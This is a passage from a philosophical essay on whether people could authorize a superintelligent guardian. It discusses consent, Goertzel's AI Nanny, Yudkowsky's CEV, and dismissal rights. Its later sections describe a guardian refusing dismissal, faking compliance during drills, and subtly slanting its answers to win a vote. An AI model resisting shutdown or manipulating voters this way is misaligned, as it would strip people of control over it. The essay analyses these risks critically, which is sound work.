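| Voted no | 1.1 billion | 14% |
| Adults who didn't vote | 2.1 billion | 25% |
| Under eighteen | 2.4 billion | 29% |

So about a third of the people alive have authorized the guardian. This isn't unusual for a democratic decision. In the British referendum of 2016, the 17.4 million people who voted to leave the European Union were only about a quarter of the population. Such shares are acceptable in ordinary democracies partly because people who lost, or were too young to vote, will have another chance to vote. Whether a third of humanity is enough therefore depends a great deal on whether there will be another vote.

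Thirty years later, in 2056, everyone who voted is at least forty-eight. Statistics Times expects the population to reach ten billion by 2058, so it would be about 9.9 billion in 2056. If two-thirds of the adults of 2026 are still alive, and yes voters survive at the same rate, 1.8 billion yes voters remain, about 18 per cent of the population.

The two-thirds is a rough assumption, but changing it can't move the answer very far. Even if nobody who voted yes had died, they would be only 27 per cent of the population. At the low end, the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) projects that 19.6 per cent of the world's people will be sixty-five or older in 2060, and all of them were adults in 2026. If they voted yes at the same rate as other adults (45.5 per cent, counting non-voters), the yes voters among them would alone be about 9 per cent of the population.

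Higher turnout wouldn't solve the problem. If every adult on earth had voted yes in 2026, they would have made up 71 per cent of the people alive. By 2056 the survivors would make up about 40 per cent, and the rest would have been children at the time of the vote or not yet born. By the mid-2080s, when the United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion, the youngest voters would be in their late seventies.

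Thomas Jefferson did a similar calculation in 1789. Using French mortality tables, he worked out that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in under nineteen years, and he told James Madison that every constitution should therefore expire after nineteen. Madison replied that people who come of age accept the existing laws tacitly by living under them, because otherwise each new adult would have to consent expressly to every law.

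Madison's answer works less well for a guardian of the whole world. David Hume had already compared tacit consent to the consent of a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. People who dislike their country's government can sometimes move to another country, though this is often difficult and expensive. Nobody could emigrate from a guardian that governed everywhere, so staying would not show that a person accepted it. To meet Rousseau's requirement that each generation be able to accept or reject its government, people would have to vote, and the guardian would have to obey the result.

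### Recent demands for the public's consent

Some people already say that nobody should create a superintelligence without the public's agreement. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people, including leading AI researchers, have signed the statement, and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. Rost also reports that prominent researchers have argued that developing a superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition.

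The statement doesn't say whose buy-in would count or how anyone would measure it, so a favourable opinion poll might be enough, or it might take a vote in every country. The demand for humanity's explicit consent sounds stricter, but it faces Rousseau's question of what right a hundred men who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who don't. If the wrong lies in exposing people to a danger they haven't accepted, 70 per cent approval removes the wrong only for those who approved. If consent must be unanimous, one person can stop everybody, including people dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Defenders can reply that a refusal leaves everyone much as they were, whereas a mistaken yes could be permanent. That is a good reason to require more than a bare majority for yes, though it doesn't establish how much more.

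Agreeing that someone may build a superintelligence also doesn't authorize it to be a guardian. A voter could be happy for a laboratory to develop one for medical research and appalled at the idea of it governing her. So even very strong buy-in of the kind the statement asks for wouldn't authorize anyone to rule. People who wanted a guardian would need to ask the public about that separately and say what powers the guardian would have.

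The timing of a vote matters too, because it could authorize a guardian only if the voters were still able to refuse. Rost treats preparing to govern a superintelligence as a separate task from preventing unsafe ones, because prevention may fail. If it does, the public might vote on a guardian only after a superintelligence exists that nobody could resist. Voters might sensibly accept the best terms on offer, but they would be like the person in Rousseau's example who meets a robber with a pistol at the edge of a wood. Handing over the purse is prudent, but it gives the robber no right to it, because giving in to force is "an act of necessity, not of will".

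## Judging actual proposals for a superintelligent guardian

If people voted on a guardian while they could still refuse one, the ballot would have to describe it. AI researchers and philosophers have published several descriptions of systems that might serve as a guardian. Most are sketches and none is a finished charter, but their terms imply quite different things about the people in the guardian's care.

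### What people have proposed

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has come closest to writing a charter. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and that nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly. He therefore suggests building one that is only somewhat cleverer than people, by which he means about as far above us as we are above apes. It would protect people from themselves and their technology while they worked out how to go further. It would be connected to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge force of robots, and its builders would give it seven goals:

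- It should not change its own goals.
- It should not rapidly change its own intelligence.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must help to end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food and housing.
- It must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do the rest.
- It should not do things whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
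- It must be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel describes the three "should nots" as strong inhibitions, which are weaker than outright bans. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He doesn't much like the idea himself. He imagines a critic calling it odious, agrees, and replies that government is odious too.

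In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an older and more ambitious proposal, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a superintelligence should aim at if its makers don't want to impose their own morality on everyone. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision was box A but his volition was box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. He proposes that the AI act on the volition of humankind, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed.

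Yudkowsky wants humankind to stay in charge of its own destiny, and he thinks one merit of his plan is that people never hand themselves over to an outside god. In this respect his AI resembles Yumi, the Japanese niece who sells her aunt Michiko's flat because Michiko would want it sold. But Yumi has to work out what Michiko would want because Michiko may no longer be able to tell her, while most people can still say what they want.

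Yudkowsky thinks that humans should let each other speak for themselves. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good. He thinks an AI needs different precautions, since a genie that granted a fatal wish would hardly be better than a murderer. The AI would therefore give some weight to a person's present decision, but could override it if her future self would predictably be horrified by it. People would move to direct voting as they became wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. Until then, the design would not make any actual vote binding.

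Yudkowsky did worry about mistakes. His system would replace itself or shut down if people's improved selves wouldn't want it. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before anyone irrevocably started the AI. He hesitated because even a good future would probably shock us, as the America of 2000 would have shocked most Americans of 1800. But the Last Judge would be one person acting once, and the shutdown would depend on what improved people would want, so actual people could not stop the system just by asking. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends the idea only to people who are extremely confident that they can get an AI to pursue complicated goals.

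Both proposals are examples of what Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign. He distinguishes it from an oracle, which only answers questions, and from a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next. The blog post *Superintelligence* (2020) quotes him as saying that a sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world". Sovereigns could operate under very different terms. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on the same chapter, a genie or a sovereign might describe its actions before taking them. Wards could then object, but only a charter could ensure that their objections had any effect.

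Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has made a vaguer proposal. He told a conference that companies should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he thinks trying to keep such machines permanently subservient won't work, and that people should relate to them as a child does to its mother. In an interview that December, he said that a baby controlling its mother is the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Zhao 2025).

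A baby controls its mother only as far as she cares about it and agrees with what it wants. She can't bear to hear it cry, so it usually gets fed, but she will still have it vaccinated while it screams because she decides what is good for it. A baby also grows up, and a good mother looks forward to that, whereas humans would never catch up with the guardian Hinton proposes.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference. ABC 17 News quotes her as calling this "the wrong way to frame it" and asking for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency". Her objection fits the insult account, since Hinton's comparison puts every adult in the position of an infant, and treating someone who isn't your child as if she were is close to a definition of paternalism. Hinton could answer that he was talking about what might keep people alive, not about what they are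 worth. A person can prefer having an AI mother to dying without thinking that she deserves to have one.

### Delegating authority and alienating it

The American political scientist Robert Dahl used "guardianship" to mean rule by people who claim the right to govern because they know best, as Plato's philosophers do. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he accepted that a democracy can leave many decisions to experts. It delegates its authority if the people keep final control over what the experts decide and can take those matters back; otherwise it alienates, or gives up, that authority.

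Whether people delegate a power or alienate it depends on whether they can take it back, not on how much they hand over. A country that gave a general every power for six months during a war, and could get those powers back, would have delegated a great deal. If it gave a committee permanent control of its coinage, with no way to change the arrangement, it would have alienated a little. People who alienate a power also give up the authority to judge whether the arrangement is working, which they would keep if they had only delegated it.

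A document's wording doesn't always show which of these has happened. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The act was written as a temporary delegation that would expire after four years. Parliament renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939, but by then the Nazis had banned every other party, and no deputy could safely have voted against renewal.

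We can learn mostly from the text of a guardian's charter what its drafters imply about the wards by asking for these terms, but whether the wards could really recover their power depends on how strong the guardian is and what it wants.

### Three charters

Suppose a cautious charter gives a guardian two powers. It may block nuclear launches for seventy-two hours after a warning of attack, and it may stop anyone from making a disease that could kill millions. It must publish every intervention for review by a panel of judges and scientists it doesn't choose. Its powers lapse after ten years unless most voters worldwide, and most voters in a majority of countries, renew them. The table compares this guardian with Goertzel's Nanny and with a sovereign that has unlimited powers and that nobody may remove.

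| Question | Catastrophe guardian, renewed by vote | Goertzel's Nanny | Unlimited, irremovable guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the request still in force? | Yes, for ten years at a time | Only while those who asked are alive and still want it | The same, though the guardian's power doesn't depend on it |
| Does it override a later refusal? | In an emergency, but not at a renewal | Yes, unless a strong majority would object | Always |
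| How much do people hand over? | Two dangers | Worldwide surveillance, and control over dangerous technology | Everything |
| Why do they hand it over? | Leaders panic, and countries can't police one another | The same reasons, and humanity needs time to grow up | Later judgment is never worth having |
| Who agreed? | A majority of voters and of countries | Some governments, or nobody | At most, everyone alive on one day |
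| On what terms? | Published actions, outside review, automatic expiry | 200 years, with no removal | None |

The cautious charter does well on the request because the request can never be more than ten years old. Even so, about 1.35 billion people aged eight to seventeen at a vote in 2026 would be adults by 2036. Just before the renewal vote, roughly a fifth of all adults would be living under a guardian they had never had a chance to vote on.

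During an emergency, the guardian would override people telling it to stop. That is the point of a Ulysses contract, and this one has a specified trigger and ends after three days. The power over diseases is harder to defend this way, because making a disease has no obvious beginning or end. That power is better seen as law enforcement that every country needs but none can carry out alone. Neither power demeans the people who ask for it, any more than a fishing quota demeans the skippers on an overfished lake.

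The dissenters still have a complaint about fairness, like the minority in Gerald Dworkin's example of a town that fluoridates its water, but they can try again in ten years.

The weak point of this charter is its scope. To stop anyone from making a deadly disease, a guardian might need to watch every laboratory, and perhaps every kitchen if the equipment became cheap enough. Goertzel also set out to keep dangerous technology under control, and he ended up proposing worldwide surveillance and a robot army. Readers should therefore judge a charter by the means it permits as well as its purpose. If the charter let the guardian inspect licensed laboratories but required a human court's warrant for private homes, the guardian would miss some dangers, but people would have handed over much less authority.

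Nobody who agreed to the Nanny would normally be alive for the last hundred years of its term. One of its goals is to help abolish involuntary death, though, so if it succeeded, some of them might still be alive then. Nothing in Goertzel's list provides for asking for anyone's consent again.

It is also unclear what the Nanny would do if people refused it later. A majority of 55 per cent seems to have no power to stop it. If a strong majority wanted it gone, it might stand down, because it is restrained from doing what a strong majority opposes. But Goertzel also says that its goals would include staying smarter and more powerful than any human for the 200 years. Asked what would happen if people worked out how to build a friendly superintelligence after only twenty years, he answers that they would have to wait another 180, and that patience is a virtue. When another critic points out that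 people might find a fatal flaw after starting it up and be unable to undo their mistake, he replies only "Oops."

Some of Goertzel's reasons are about coordination. He says that if the United States stopped developing dangerous technology, China and Russia would probably treat this as an opportunity. But he also wants the Nanny to protect us while we "grow up" collectively, and he attributes the need for it to the unsavoury side of human nature. He illustrates how it could spot a rival AI by comparing it to a clever, friendly person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is about the Nanny's ability to notice, not anyone's moral standing, and he includes himself among the supervised. Still, a voter could fairly ask why he compares people to children and chimps to explain a proposal that rests largely on coordination.

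Goertzel says that installing the Nanny would require either more cooperation among the most powerful governments than we see today, or one party that acted without asking everyone else's permission. He finds both conceivable. In the second case, the rest of humanity would be in Nora's position when Helen secretly paid off her credit cards.

The Nanny's time limit is less reassuring than it seems, because the Nanny must end by handing the world to a more intelligent AI, whereas a human nanny leaves the children to run their own lives. Goertzel hopes that people will have learned by then how to build a good one. If they haven't, he suggests starting the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more years. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a design that could either delay the Singularity, meaning the arrival of vastly superhuman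 AI, or prevent it "eternally".

The Nanny must also be open-minded towards suggestions from intelligent and thoughtful humans, and somebody has to decide which humans those are. If the Nanny decides, the wards it thinks stupid can't appeal to anyone, and they may include the people it has treated worst. It would take little effort to let anyone file a complaint and have a human panel sort them. Goertzel probably just wanted to keep out cranks, but a charter in his words would rank the wards unnecessarily.

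The unlimited guardian fails on almost every question, mostly for familiar reasons. Choosing it would not be humble, because the people who chose it would be relying on their own judgment about the most important question anyone has ever faced while declaring that nobody's judgment on it would ever count again. The danger that one foolish dismissal might kill everyone is a serious reason to make the guardian's protection against extinction hard to remove. But that danger doesn't explain why the guardian should also have power over schools and courts, so giving it those powers implies a lower opinion of the people under its care than the danger alone does. The insult would fall mainly on later generations, who would be treated from birth as unfit to change the arrangement.

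### Why kind owners don't satisfy Sparrow

The cautious charter might still put people in the power of something they couldn't resist. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this alone condemns a superintelligence, however kind. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) responds to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we are lucky the computers might decide to keep us as pets, arguing that "the pets of kind owners are still pets".

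His argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. According to Pettit, one person dominates another if she can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when it depends only on her decision and nothing forces her to consider the other person's interests as that person sees them. She can dominate someone without interfering, or even wanting to. For example, a dog whose owner gives it the run of the house is free to play only as long as the owner allows it.

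One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only in our interests, so its power wouldn't be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that this would also be true of a benevolent dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions and block the ones they aren't convinced by. Citizens can, as a last resort, overthrow their government. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit it, so only its own wishes would prevent it from harming us.

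Its makers might instead build it so that it could never want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He doubts that anyone could impose such a restriction on a superintelligence, and he points out that fixing its goals permanently would make matters worse if its idea of our interests differed from ours.

Sparrow also predicts that people would try to please a superintelligence as dogs and cats try to please us. This contrasts with Pettit's "eyeball test", which citizens pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Flattering a power that could kill them needn't make people servile by Hill's test, since they may know perfectly well that they are its moral equals, but their children would grow up watching the flattery and might not know this.

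On Sparrow's account, it matters very little that humans, unlike pets, would have asked for their guardian. Domination depends on what the guardian can do, and a vote doesn't make the guardian any weaker. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses a definition that leaves more room for consent. He describes a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' agreement and for their benefit. The coach has power over them without disempowering them. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power and mostly stays neutral about what makes power illegitimate, so someone who accepted his definition could argue that a valid authorization removes the domination.

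The coach is a helpful example partly because his players can leave the team and the club can dismiss him. Suppose that Michiko freely chose Yumi as her guardian, and that the family court and the outside supervisor then disappeared. Yumi's authority would still come from her aunt, and if she were honest and followed her aunt's wishes, she wouldn't be insulting her. But Michiko's safety would now depend entirely on Yumi's honesty. It seems that Yumi's power would be legitimate in its origin, but Michiko would no longer be free in Pettit's sense.

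Authorization can therefore answer the charge of insult while leaving Sparrow's objection largely intact. That objection also applies to the wards' own conduct. Accepting a master is much easier to reconcile with self-respect when the alternative is extinction than when it is a minor inconvenience. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but says we should see that prospect as a "threat rather than promise".

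Sparrow's argument also applies beyond guardianship. A superintelligence that only ran hospitals would still dominate us in Pettit's sense if it could take over everything else whenever it chose. Sparrow accepts this and concludes that we should reconsider whether to research AI at all. But for people already living alongside an all-powerful superintelligence, domination would be no special reason to refuse it a limited mandate, because refusing wouldn't make them any freer. Agreeing on some limits might even be better, if there were a fair chance that it would keep to them.

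### Dismissing a stronger party

Suppose the wards have a right to dismiss the guardian by an ordinary majority vote, and they use it. Whether the guardian leaves depends on what reason it would have to obey the vote.

The guardian might step down because people can force it to. The operators of the nuclear missiles could keep a manual switch that disconnects the guardian's blocking devices. This is a good reason to give a guardian specific devices instead of general control. The switch could work against a system with limited abilities, but it may not work against a superintelligence, which could persuade the operators not to use it or find a way around it.

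The guardian might step down because another powerful system forced it to. Bales mentions that AI systems might set up institutions among themselves that limit their power over humans, for instance if some of them cared about human flourishing and others didn't. People would then depend on the systems that enforced the limits. That is probably better than depending on a single guardian, just as a human ward is better off when a court supervises the guardian, but people would have little way to tell whether the enforcers and the guardian were colluding.

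Otherwise the guardian would leave only if it was willing to. Even so, the right to dismiss it would mean something. A prisoner has a right not to be beaten even when he is alone with a violent guard, and that right affects what we can say about the guard afterwards. If the guardian stayed after a vote to dismiss it, it could no longer claim to act in humanity's name, and any human officials who kept working for it would know that they were serving a usurper. By including the right, the drafters also imply that the final judgment belongs to the wards. But the right can't protect them from a guardian that has stopped caring about it.

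A guardian that is willing to leave might treat a vote to dismiss it as binding, as a doctor should treat Bob's refusal of a feeding tube. Or it might treat the vote as advice, and leave only if it agreed, on reflection, that leaving was best for everyone. If the vote is only advice, the wards can dismiss the guardian only when it agrees with them, and it is least likely to agree when it has gone wrong in a way it can't see. A charter should therefore require the guardian to leave when dismissed, even if it thinks the wards are making a mistake. Yudkowsky's system would not meet this requirement, because it would shut down only if improved versions of us wanted it to.

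People couldn't tell these guardians apart by watching them govern, but they could learn something from drills. The drafters might make the guardian give up its powers for one month every year while people ran things themselves. If it made excuses in the second year, that would be a very valuable warning, because it would perhaps still be weak enough to stop. The drills would also keep people capable of managing without it. But a guardian that meant to keep its power later would have every reason to hand it over during the drills, so twenty successful drills would be only moderately reassuring. Drills would also be hardest to hold on the most dangerous subjects, where wards most need to know whether the guardian would give up its power. A guardian against nuclear war, for example, could hardly suspend its protection for a month.

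### Requests that the guardian or the danger produced

The wards' request for a guardian may not be their own, because a superintelligence that wanted the job could help bring it about. Bales notes, drawing on the political theorist Steven Lukes, that one way to exercise power is to shape people's beliefs and preferences to suit your interests. People would seldom refuse a guardian that did this, so it would seldom have to override them.

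A superintelligent system could influence the vote on its own guardianship without using force. Suppose that, in the years before the vote, billions of people ask the same system about their health, their work and the news. Its answers are accurate, but they mention human blunders slightly more often than human successes. Seventy per cent of voters then sincerely ask for a guardian. Bostrom raised a similar worry that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might use its answers to "subtly manipulate us into promoting its own hidden agenda".

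Persuasion doesn't always spoil a request. If a doctor shows a patient her X-ray and she agrees to an operation, she has still decided for herself. Voters could likewise decide for themselves if a superintelligence persuaded them by publishing a forecast of a war that nobody else had foreseen, with evidence that human experts could check. A useful test is whether people would still have made the request if they had known exactly how their minds were changed. The patient would still have agreed to the operation, but voters who had read ten thousand faintly gloomy answers might well not have asked for the guardian.

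Japan uses notaries and England uses independent certifiers to guard against requests that the would-be guardian arranged. Humanity has no such outsider, because any human who certified the vote might have been asking the same system for advice. But it could forbid any system that might become the guardian to discuss the question, and hold the vote before such a system becomes part of everyone's life. A narrow charter also helps with later votes, because a guardian that controls only missiles has fewer ways to influence the people who decide whether to renew it.

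If the request results from manipulation, the verdict on insult also changes. Suppose voters approve a preamble declaring human beings unfit to govern themselves, because the guardian has taught them to think so. Although the voters approved the words, the low opinion comes from the guardian, which has insulted them in a way they are unlikely to notice.

Their later contentment wouldn't show otherwise. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines a well-meaning AI that places all of humanity under a conservatorship, the American term for guardianship of an adult. He compares people's possible satisfaction with it to American slave owners' claim, in their own defence, that their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook adds that people deprived of their freedom can't be truly happy, which seems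 too strong, since some wards probably would be. But their happiness couldn't undo the insult any more than Nora's thanks in June could.

A request can also come from a lack of alternatives. Hinton, as quoted in zhangxinyue (2025), presented the choice this way when he said, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Goertzel challenges his critics to name an option that is less odious but still realistic. Krook describes a catch-22 in which people either assert their own agency and get worse results or submit to the AI. His version is the least convincing as a case of necessity. It is sometimes reasonable to accept worse results in order to run one's own life, as Nora thought when she kept the workshop and paid her debts slowly, and Krook himself thinks that nothing could make up for the loss of autonomy.

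When a danger is real, whether people can validly consent to protection depends partly on who caused the danger. A woman with appendicitis has no good alternative to surgery, but her consent is valid because the surgeon didn't cause the appendicitis. If a gang breaks a shopkeeper's windows and then offers to protect his shop for a fee, his agreement gives the gang no right to the money. Goertzel's Nanny is more like the surgeon if the main threat comes from terrorists with cheap weapons. Hinton's mother is a more awkward case, because she would protect us from superintelligence itself, and companies that were building it would be offering a gentler kind as the remedy. They may not intend a threat, and each may believe that a rival will go ahead if it doesn't. Even so, they would be in a poor position to claim that the public had authorized the result.

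If people authorize a guardian because they need its help to survive, they largely aren't demeaning themselves, because asking for that help doesn't imply that they deserve a master. But their consent gives the guardian less authority than a free choice would, and that authority lasts only as long as the danger does. Similarly, the woman with appendicitis consented only to an operation, so her surgeon can't use that consent a year later to manage her money.
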